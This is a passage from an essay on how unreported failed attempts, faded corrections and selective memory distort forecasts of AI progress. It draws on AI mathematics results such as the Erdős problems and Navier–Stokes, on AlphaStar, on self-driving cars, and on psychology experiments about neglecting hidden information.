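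The quick replacement fits OpenAI's explanation better than a serious failure of capability, which would probably have taken longer to fix. It would also make sense if the shelved model was too small an improvement to be worth launching. The benefits OpenAI advertised were better documents, closer attention to instructions and greater efficiency. They don't show whether OpenAI had made the model persistent without making it overstep, or had given up some persistence to release it.

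## Successes announced without the number of attempts

Observers noticed Google's silence about AlphaProof because they were waiting for a score. Most failed attempts go unnoticed because nobody outside knew that anyone was trying. People who set an AI to work on an unsolved problem and get nowhere usually tell no one, while people who get a proof announce it. This reporting bias makes successes a larger share of published results than of actual attempts, so someone who weighs every published result correctly can still make a forecast that is too optimistic.

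### Ten headlines

Suppose a company announces that its AI has proved ten open conjectures. The AI succeeded half the time if it tried 20, but only 1% of the time if it tried 1,000. Readers can't work out the success rate unless the company also reports the number of attempts.

A headline that reports ten solved problems but not the number of attempts is weak evidence of a strong system. A reader might consider two explanations equally likely. Either the company tried 20 problems with a strong system, which solves half of all problems, or it tried 1,000 with a weak one, which solves 1 percent. The chance of exactly ten successes is about 18 percent with the strong system and 13 percent with the weak one. The likelihood ratio is 1.4, so by Bayes' rule her probability that the system is strong should rise only from 50 to 58 percent. Knowing the number of attempts would settle the question,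 because the weak system has practically no chance of solving ten problems out of 20.

Counting headlines can also suggest a trend that isn't there. If ten times as many people try the same system on similar problems, they will announce about ten times as many proofs, even though the system hasn't improved. Something like this probably happened with the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that efforts to solve them with AI had grown dramatically by the end of 2025. Some of the rise in announced solutions that winter would therefore have happened even without better models.

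### Tao's warning and a database of failures

The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists more than 1,200 of Erdős's problems, of which 652 were open in August 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, began giving batches of them to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The model made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to present the problems as easier. On Christmas morning they announced a solution to problem 333, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. By 4 January they had a solution to problem 728 that nobody could find in earlier work.

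More solutions followed that month. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, praised some of them but warned in a Mastodon post on 17 January that failures were going unreported. Tao (2026) argued that people who make no progress on an open problem have little incentive to say so, and that such reports are less likely to "go viral". He put the true success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two". With more than 600 problems open, that is still enough for between 6 and 12 solutions, which could supply several weeks of announcements. Tao considered this number impressive, but said that the solved problems were overwhelmingly among the easiest and did not suggest that a typical Erdős problem was within reach.

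Readers can also misjudge how hard the solved problems were. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's warning that the problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that many never received serious study. A problem may have stayed open for 50 years because generations of mathematicians failed to solve it or because nobody tried. Tao also noticed that the solutions with the most AI involvement tended to be the simplest. He attributed this partly to selection, since people can easily run an AI unattended on hundreds of obscure problems, some of which have straightforward answers.

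Tao based his figure on *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a public site that Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven started. It logs attempts by leading language models on Erdős problems and on questions from MathOverflow, a forum for professional mathematicians. Most of the early attempts used GPT-5.2 Pro. The labels reviewers can give an attempt include incorrect, trivial, partial, plausible and accepted, as well as one for answers that repeat a known result and another for answers that satisfy the wording of a problem but miss its point.

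The site is a better guide than headlines, but it doesn't give an exact success rate. Its "solved" status means only that a model claimed a solution, and attempts that no one has reviewed may be wrong. It also accepts contributions from volunteers, who choose which problems to try and which attempts to submit, so someone who tried a problem 20 times could submit only the best attempt.

Tao returned to the subject in a July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. In the essay based on it, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he turned the claim that AI can do research mathematics into a template: some tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Each "some" is a blank, and two people who disagree about what AI can do may have filled the blanks differently.

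Tao listed four things that companies and users often don't disclose when they announce a success: the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing power used, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. He said little else about capability, because his essay was about what mathematicians should value if AI becomes good at research. But he did point to one project, First Proof, that had disclosed most of this information.

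### Studies with a fixed list of problems

Researchers can remove much of the reporting bias by choosing the problems beforehand and publishing the result for every one. Several teams did this in 2026, and their success rates ranged from zero to 90 percent.

In January a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 of the conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. According to Quanta Magazine, the team used the company's Gemini model to solve four and to find forgotten solutions to nine more. All 13 make up 1.9 percent of the 700, and the four new solutions make up 0.6 percent. At least nine of the 700 weren't open, so neither figure is quite a success rate on open problems.

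A second DeepMind team, led by George Tsoukalas, announced in May that its system, which had to write its proofs in Lean, had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5 percent, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the 353 were Lean statements rather than whole problems, and that some covered one part of a problem or a variant of it. The nine resolved statements came from seven problems, of which four were unambiguously settled. A fifth depended on how one reads the word "density", and the other two remain open. Both the numerator and the denominator of a published success rate can therefore need checking, even when the researchers have disclosed every attempt.

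First Proof, by contrast, uses problems that mathematicians have met in their own research and already solved, but whose solutions they have never put online. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the first ten problems as an informal experiment, with no rules and no grading. For the second ten, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and collected 39 submissions. Thirty experts refereed the submissions without knowing their source, with two or three referees for each. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade, which Tao describes as meaning that the solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Computing costs ranged from tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

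"Seven of ten" counts a problem as solved if any of the four systems solved it. Four systems that each had an independent 26 percent chance of solving each problem would also solve about seven of ten on average. A mathematician who used only one such system would get no solution about three times in four.

A later study, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), used the referees' reports to test programs that look for errors in proofs. It excluded one system whose proofs were full of errors, and then every submission on which the referees disagreed. Of the 16 that remained, 3 were correct and 13 were flawed. This is not the success rate for the whole batch, because the study chose the 16 for another purpose and a proof with small flaws could still pass in First Proof. But it is a reason not to read "seven of ten" as the chance that any one answer is right.

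The organisers released the third batch's solutions on 14 October. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores of five systems, each of which had 24 hours and one submission per problem. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems, so it was right on 30 percent of the full set but 60 percent of those it answered. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who wants as many problems solved as possible, and the higher one to someone deciding whether to trust an answer from Siege.

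These scores don't show how much AI improved between the two batches. Each batch had only ten problems, the two sets of problems were different, and the second batch's score of seven combines the results of four systems.

### FrontierMath Erdős

In September, Epoch AI released a benchmark that fills in nearly all of Tao's blanks. Epoch's Tom Adamczewski wrote the paper with Bloom, who picked 68 conjectures that he thought were among the hardest and most interesting open problems on his site. A human who settled any one of them could expect to publish the result in a high-level journal. An AI must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help or internet access. It gets one attempt at each, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

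Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". They tested five models on 68 problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled 2, or 3 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. The two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took about 15 hours each.

Even this carefully defined score depended on the spending limit. OpenAI hadn't yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the researchers used an older model's prices and accidentally let Astra spend almost twice the limit. Astra disproved a third conjecture in that run, for $405, but the researchers left this result out of the score, which would otherwise have been 4 percent.

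The difference between two solutions and none is small. A model with a 3 percent chance of solving each of the 68 problems would score zero about 13 percent of the time. Repeated attempts are better evidence that GPT-6 Astra was ahead. The researchers gave it more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved one of the two problems it had originally solved in all six attempts and the other in all four. Luck is an unlikely explanation for that consistency, and the other models had failed on both problems.

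Across all these attempts, GPT-6 Astra settled five conjectures:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

It also failed in all 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures. If a company had done this work privately and announced only the successes, readers would have heard that its AI had settled five important questions, including one that Erdős had been asking since 1931. They would have had no way to learn about the 172 failures or the total cost of more than $220,000.

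The failures also show that a single average can mislead. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on the five problems in the table and in none of the 172 attempts on the others. Its chance of success was very high on a few problems and apparently close to zero on most, so no average, including 3 percent, describes a typical problem.

### Why the success rates differ

GPT-6 Astra solved 70 percent of the problems in First Proof's third batch, and an early version of it solved 3 percent of those in FrontierMath Erdős. Both scores include the failures, so reporting bias can't explain the gap.

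| Study | Problems | Check on the answers | Limit or cost | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 Erdős statements already written in Lean | Lean | A few hundred dollars per problem | 2.5% |
| First Proof, second batch | 10 with unpublished solutions | Expert referees | Tens to hundreds of dollars per problem | 70%, by any of four systems |
| First Proof, third batch | 10 with unpublished solutions | Expert referees | 24 hours, one submission | 0% to 90% |
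| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 difficult open conjectures | Lean | $300 and 72 hours, one attempt | 3% for one model, 0% for four |

The choice of problems matters most. Every First Proof problem has a fairly short proof, because its contributor had already found one. Nobody knew whether the 68 Erdős conjectures had proofs of manageable length, and Bloom had set no upper limit on difficulty. Mathematicians had also given most of these conjectures a great deal of attention, so they would probably have found any easy solutions already.

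The requirement for a formal proof makes the Erdős benchmark harder still. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Epoch AI, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain. A model could find a correct argument for one of the 68 conjectures and run out of money while translating it. In First Proof, by contrast, systems write in ordinary language and can pass with small errors.

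GPT-6 Astra also had web search for First Proof, while in the Erdős test it had only an offline collection of mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. The time limits don't help explain the gap, since the Erdős test allowed three times as long.

AI can also improve a lot while its success rate stays similar. Tao's estimate in January was 1 to 2 percent, the Tsoukalas study in May found 2.5 percent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent in September. But the January successes were mostly easy problems that few people had studied, while the September list consisted entirely of problems that Bloom considered difficult and important. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of that standard before the benchmark began.

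Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 solved conjectures as of 29 October, up from 5. The page counts solutions from anyone, with or without AI, and many came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 manuscripts that month, so the total can't be compared with GPT-6 Astra's score of 3 percent. The list of problems is still fixed, but the page doesn't record how many attempts outsiders made or what they spent.

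Still, a quarter of the listed problems were settled within about two months. A forecaster would have been too pessimistic if she had taken 3 percent as a measure of how far AI was from solving such problems, rather than of what one model could do for $300. She could have avoided this mistake by noticing that GPT-6 Astra had already settled more of them with more money and more attempts.

### How people treat results they don't see

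Reporting bias would do little harm if readers corrected for it. A reader who knew that companies announce only successes could expect a certain number of announcements each month and lengthen her timeline when fewer came. The economist Benjamin Enke tested whether people make this kind of correction.

In the experiment in Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. Each saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the same side of 100 as the guess. If there were fewer than three, it added numbers from the other side to make three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

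Suppose a participant sees 130 and guesses that the average is above 100. The computer then shows 110, 130 and 150 and keeps two numbers back. The four visible numbers average 130. But the hidden ones must be 50, 70 or 90, which average 70, so the best estimate is

(130 + 110 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110

Many participants answered 130, as someone who forgets the hidden numbers would. Enke looked for the rule that best described each person's answers. For 60 percent of participants, it was either the correct calculation or complete neglect of the hidden numbers. Few people with a consistent rule fell between the two.

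A comparison group had the same information but saw a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden number. Their estimates were much less biased, so hiding the numbers caused the bias. Enke found that a reminder to think about the numbers not shown cut the neglect by about half, which suggests that many participants could have made the correction but hadn't thought of it. Neglect also increased when he made the arithmetic more complicated, even though working out a hidden number was no harder.

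Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game where people learned from others' outcomes. Neither experiment was about AI. Readers of AI news have a harder task than Enke's participants in one way, because no one tells them how many results are missing or what rule decides which ones they see. But people who follow AI closely may have learned to ask, as Tao did. Enke's reminder suggests that companies could help other readers by giving the number of attempts beside each success.

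The neglect in Enke's experiment also pushed some estimates down. Participants who first guessed below 100 saw mostly low numbers, and their final estimates were too low. Similarly, someone who expects AI to disappoint and follows people who collect its mistakes could see too many failures and forget the successes. What mathematicians and companies choose to publish biases reporting towards optimism about AI mathematics, but a particular reader's selection of news may favour pessimism.

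### When one success is enough

Some claims don't depend on the number of attempts. One correct example is enough to show that an AI can produce an important new proof at all. After OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture, Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". His judgement of the proof would be the same whether OpenAI had tried one problem or a thousand. Luck is not a serious alternative explanation, because nobody produces 18 pages of correct and original mathematics by chance.

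Many milestones are claims of this kind. A forecaster who predicts when AI will first settle a famous conjecture should treat the question as resolved at the first confirmed success, however many attempts failed before it. Until then, each failure mattered because it made an early success somewhat less likely.

The other items on Tao's list can still undermine a claim based on one success. If a model found the answer in an old paper, as GPT-5 did in the case OpenAI researchers publicised in October 2025, it has shown that it can search the literature but not that it can prove something new. If an expert guided the model through the difficult steps, the proof may be excellent without showing what AI can do alone. Paul Christiano had a different reason for ruling out the best of many attempts in his IMO bet, which was about performance under contest conditions.

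The number of attempts matters for cost, reliability and speed. Where a program can check answers, failures mainly cost money. Adamczewski and Bloom divide $300 by a 3 percent success rate and get about $10,000 for each solved conjecture, which they say may be modest for an important problem. With further attempts, total spending rose about elevenfold, to over $220,000, but the number of solved conjectures rose only from two to five, at an average of $44,000 each. To predict how soon AI will settle hundreds of such problems a year, a forecaster needs to know whether that price is falling.

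When people have to do the checking, each failure also takes an expert's time. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. A mathematician who receives ten such papers, one of them correct, may have to read all ten to find it. The correct one shows that the system can do the work, but she needs to know about the other nine to decide whether the system is worth using.

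## Corrections and setbacks that fade from memory

Even a reader who hears about every attempt can end up with the wrong forecast if a success later turns out to be smaller than it looked. She has to hear the correction, reverse the right part of her update, and remember the correction the next time she forecasts.

### What a correction leaves behind

In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. Early on, the participants read that a closet held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many still used the paint and gas to explain the fire when answering questions about it, even though they could recall the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It was weaker when the correction came with another explanation, such as signs of arson.

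A false claim usually has only a small effect after it is corrected. In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that people who had read a false claim and its correction still differed slightly, on average, from people who had read neither. The correlation was 0.05, where zero would mean that the correction had worked completely. Corrections were less effective when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, or when the correction was delayed. They were more effective when the original source made them.

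In these experiments everyone read the correction, but in ordinary life many people never see it. Hao Peng, Daniel Romero and Emőke-Ágnes Horvát tracked the online attention given to 3,851 scientific papers that were later retracted. After publication, these papers drew more attention, including from news outlets, than similar papers that were not retracted. By the time of the retraction, people had mostly stopped discussing the findings, and the remaining discussion was about the retraction itself. Even before the retractions, though, Twitter posts about these papers were more critical than posts about the others.

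### Bad news a month later

In an experiment published in 2020, the economist Florian Zimmermann tested how people respond over time to unwelcome news that they have definitely received. Participants took an intelligence test and estimated their chance of ranking in the top half of a group of ten. Zimmermann then told them whether they had scored above or below each of three randomly chosen members of their group. Some gave a new estimate immediately and others a month later.

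The feedback was informative enough that someone with no idea of her rank should go from 50 percent to about 26 percent after losing two of the three comparisons, and to about 74 percent after winning two. Participants who answered immediately revised in both directions. After a month, good news still had its effect, but the effect of bad news had largely disappeared. Participants also recalled bad news less accurately. Rewards for accurate beliefs reduced the bias.

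David Huffman, Collin Raymond and Julia Shvets found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, among managers who competed repeatedly in a workplace tournament and learned their results each time. The managers remembered their past results as better than they were, and those with the most inflated memories tended to be the most overconfident about the next round.

Both studies concern people's opinions of their own performance. News about AI is less personal for most readers, so these results apply most directly to someone whose public forecast has failed.

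Forgetting a setback does no harm to a forecaster who keeps her old forecast and adjusts it, but it can make her too optimistic if she works out a new forecast from memory. Suppose she starts at 25 percent, rises to 40 after a success with a likelihood ratio of 2, and returns to 25 after a setback with a ratio of one half. If she wrote down that last number, she can forget both events. But if a year later she starts again from 25 percent and remembers only the success, she will say 40 percent, even though she updated correctly when the news came out.

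### AlphaStar

DeepMind announced on 24 January 2019 that AlphaStar had beaten two professional StarCraft II players, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch, 5–0 each. It described AlphaStar as the first AI to beat a top professional at the game. Many observers concluded that StarCraft was solved, which went further than DeepMind's claim.

Critics objected within days. DeepMind had reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than its opponents, but in short bursts during battles it made well over 1,000 precise actions a minute. It also received information about the whole visible part of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera. DeepMind had trained another version to use a camera, and MaNa beat it live during the announcement.

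DeepMind then accepted tighter limits. The version it described in *Nature* that October used a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Playing anonymously on the game's European server, it reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. It ranked above 99.8 percent of active players. That was far better than most experts had managed with any earlier program, but about one ranked player in 500 was still as good or better.

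After a correction, a forecaster should hold the forecast she would have made if the first report had been accurate. Suppose she gave AI a 30 percent chance of beating the best players under human limits by the end of 2020, and thought the January result was six times as likely in a world where that would happen as in one where it wouldn't. Her forecast should have risen to 72 percent. If she then judged the corrected result only twice as likely, her forecast should have fallen to 46 percent. Returning to 30 would have been an overreaction, so LGS's complaint that people "never updated back" applies only to those who stayed near 72.

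LGS wrote in 2023 that no program was superhuman at StarCraft, and this still appears to be true. The makers of a later program, SCC, reported that it beat top professionals at a live event, but no program seems to have consistently beaten the strongest players under human-like limits. Seven years without a superhuman program is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks. DeepMind stopped playing public matches against professionals after 2019, so a forecaster cannot tell from this record how well a determined attempt would do today.

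The continued influence effect should also have been weak here, because critics both called the result misleading and attributed the victories to speed and vision. That gave people a replacement explanation, much as signs of arson replaced the paint and gas in the fire experiment. People may instead have missed the Grandmaster result, which was a more careful but less dramatic demonstration than the January matches.

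### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

On 17 October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in papers he had not seen. Weil deleted his post, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

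The underlying work was sound. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) describes how the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open and asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used it to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11. Weil's post gave the same numbers but changed "found in the literature" to "solved".

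Howlett published this account in *Scientific American* four months after the false claim and mentions neither Weil's post nor Bloom's correction. The account explains exactly what GPT-5 had done, so the omission does not mislead readers about its ability. But they would not learn that an OpenAI executive had announced a literature search as a set of discoveries, which is evidence about how far to trust a company's next announcement. People can forget that evidence even while they remember the technical facts correctly.

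Later solutions make the correction easier to forget. By February 2026, according to Howlett, AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" status. Most of this was still literature search, but in at least two cases a model had produced an original proof with little human help. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture followed in May. Someone who hears about these results may remember Weil's claim as premature, but it was false. GPT-5 had not done what the claim described, and proofs by newer models are not evidence that it had.

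A sceptic could also have read too much into the correction. In the same article, Howlett wrote that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems", a judgement that held for about three months. Weil's mistake showed that one announcement was wrong, but it was much weaker evidence about how soon a model would produce a real solution, because it revealed no failed attempt to find one.

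### The Navier–Stokes claim

OpenAI made a much larger claim on 8 September 2026, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, in which the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving this, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof that a fluid at rest can develop a singularity when a smooth outside force acts on it, while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents found the argument in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean.

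The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Two require a proof that flows stay smooth without an outside force, and two require a proof that flows can break down when such a force is allowed. OpenAI claimed to have proved the second pair, so its result would settle the problem on the institute's terms. But most people who speak of the Navier–Stokes problem mean a fluid with no outside force, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

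Coverage of the Navier–Stokes result included caution from the first day, but people who read only the headlines would have missed it. The second paragraph of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) includes the caveat "If the result holds up to further scrutiny". Two days later, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone but said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved".

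The main technical criticism came in October, when Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof is not a faithful translation of the written one. To illustrate the danger with a small example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The polynomial equals (x + 1)(x − 1)², but the proof used (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model corrected the factors and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted. Anyone who took that acceptance as a check of the original argument would have been misled.

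In OpenAI's case, Bastounis and colleagues found differences between the paper and the Lean code. One estimate needs four extra derivatives in the paper and five in the code, and the two versions state and prove a bound on the fluid's pressure differently. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

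This correction should therefore lower confidence in the paper's individual steps far more than in the result. Someone who remembers only that Cambridge researchers found a mismatch could easily conclude that they had refuted the proof. A joint statement that gathered more than 8,000 signatures could mislead in the same way. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the signatories objected to OpenAI's conduct, saying it had rushed the announcement without time to write it up properly or cite earlier work.

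The written argument has since received some support from people who worked through it. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote a two-part account meant to make it readable. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) builds a shrinking vortex that almost satisfies the equations. *Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) adds rapid oscillations whose average effect cancels most of the remaining error, then makes successively smaller corrections until only a smooth force remains. The fluid's top speed grows slightly faster than 1 ÷ √(time remaining before blowup).

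Lei and Ren claim no original contribution, but they change several steps. They cancel the whole of one error term where OpenAI's paper first cancels its leading part, and they calculate the pressure less often. People who can simplify a proof have usually understood it, so these changes are better evidence for the written argument than the Lean code alone. Both parts are preprints, and any unnoticed gap in the original could remain in their version.

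On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result, a singularity with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that their 79-page paper depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released. Soon after the announcement, nobody outside the team had checked the claim, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

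If it holds, people will have less reason to remember that OpenAI's September result required a force. That limit will still matter to anyone who later asks what AI could do in September 2026.

Official recognition will come too late to help forecasters. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Clay Institute requires a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, stand for at least two years and win general acceptance. A Navier–Stokes proof announced in 2026 can't meet those conditions before late 2028, so the lack of a prize is not yet evidence against it.

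### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts on 6 October 2026, covering 372 groups of related results. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements.

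Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

Of the 722 manuscripts, three (0.4 percent) were withdrawn and 17 (2.4 percent) were changed. Neither figure measures the error rate, because people had barely begun to read the rest. Infobae reported that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof by late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

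A correct result can also be unimportant. Kevin Buzzard, who works on number theory and Lean at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field. Infobae reports that only seven seemed relevant to him, and that Lean had verified only one.

A forecaster impressed by the release should hardly have changed her mind over three withdrawals, unless she had assumed that every manuscript was correct. She should have cared more about how many results experts would eventually confirm and find interesting, which nobody could have told her in November.

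OpenAI made this correction publicly within a day, and both specialist and general news outlets covered it. Nearly eight weeks after the release, an Infobae headline about it still included the word "errors". AI forecasters may still have ignored the withdrawals, but a lack of publicity would not easily explain why.

### Self-driving cars

The case of self-driving cars covers a longer period, and people disagree even about what the original forecasts were. LGS remembers many people believing that truck drivers would soon lose their jobs, while Paul Christiano remembers widespread scepticism. Published forecasts from 2016 partly support both memories.

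| Forecast made in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk: a Tesla will drive itself across the US by the end of 2017 | Missed |
| Ford: cars without steering wheels will carry ride-hailing passengers in 2021 | Missed; Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft's president: most Lyft rides will be in self-driving cars within five years | Missed; Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
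| Christiano: 60% chance of ride-hailing in about ten large US cities by mid-2023 | Missed |
| AI researchers in Katja Grace's survey: AI will drive trucks better than people by 2027 (median) | Not yet due |
| Steven Shladover, an engineer at Berkeley: cars will drive themselves in all conditions by about 2075 | Not yet due |

The optimism LGS remembers was real, but it came largely from companies that were building or selling the technology. AI researchers did not generally share it, and their median forecast put trucks 11 years away. Christiano's memory fits the survey better, though he was describing people he knew, and he too had leaned towards predicting an event that did not happen.

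People remember their own forecasts poorly. In 1972 Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students in Israel to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Later they asked the students to recall their estimates. Most remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

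This hindsight bias can make a failed forecast seem to require almost no update. Christiano gave driverless taxis a 60 percent chance, so their absence called for an update one and a half times as large as their arrival would have. A forecaster who said 60 percent but remembers saying 30 will think their absence called for less than half the update that their arrival would have. Christiano made bets and LGS complained about forgetfulness, both to guard against this, but only the bets left a record that others can check.

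LGS remembers more optimism than the survey shows, which hindsight bias doesn't explain. Public promises may have been easier to remember than private doubts. LGS also recalls worrying, when buying a car in 2018, that self-driving models would reduce its resale value within three to five years, so the belief was strong enough to affect at least one purchase.

By early 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was selling driverless rides in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami, and was preparing to open in more cities. The service Christiano described, able to cover about half of the commutes in each of ten cities, was therefore becoming plausible about two and a half years after the date he gave. Trucks were further behind. Aurora, which makes self-driving systems for trucks, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but soon put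 a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer.

Investors changed their minds about Waymo in both directions. Analysts valued the company at $175 billion in 2018, investors in a later funding round valued it at about $30 billion, and investors in February 2026 valued it at $126 billion. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would see a modest decline and miss the years when investors had almost given up on the company.

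## Whether hope, fear or loyalty bends the update

Waymo's investors stood to gain or lose money on their forecasts. People who follow AI may also have fears about it, or a career or public record to protect, and any of these could make them give some news more weight. Psychologists and economists have tested the general idea, mostly by giving people good and bad news about themselves. In several early experiments, people weighed the two differently, but critics have since argued that one of the main methods would show a difference even in people with no bias.

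### Good and bad news about oneself

In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked 19 people to estimate their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, participants saw the average rate for people like them. In a second session, they estimated all 80 again. In the paper's illustration, someone who estimated a 40 percent risk of cancer learns that the average is 30 percent and lowers the estimate to 31, while someone who estimated 10 percent sees the same average and raises the estimate only to 14.

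For every extra 10 points by which an estimate missed the average, participants revised it by about 7 more points if the news was good and about 3 more if it was bad. All 19 participants showed this difference to some degree. They remembered good and bad averages equally well, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference. Brain scans suggested a mechanism, as activity in part of the right frontal cortex tracked the size of unwelcome errors less closely in the more optimistic participants.

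An average rate doesn't settle how far a particular person should move towards it, so economists designed experiments in which Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, studied students' beliefs about how they ranked in a group of ten for intelligence and for attractiveness. The students learned whether they ranked above or below other members picked at random. After good news, they followed Bayes' rule fairly closely. After bad news, they took little account of how strong the evidence was, revised less predictably, and became reluctant to learn more. In a control task where the rank meant nothing to them, the direction of the news made no difference.

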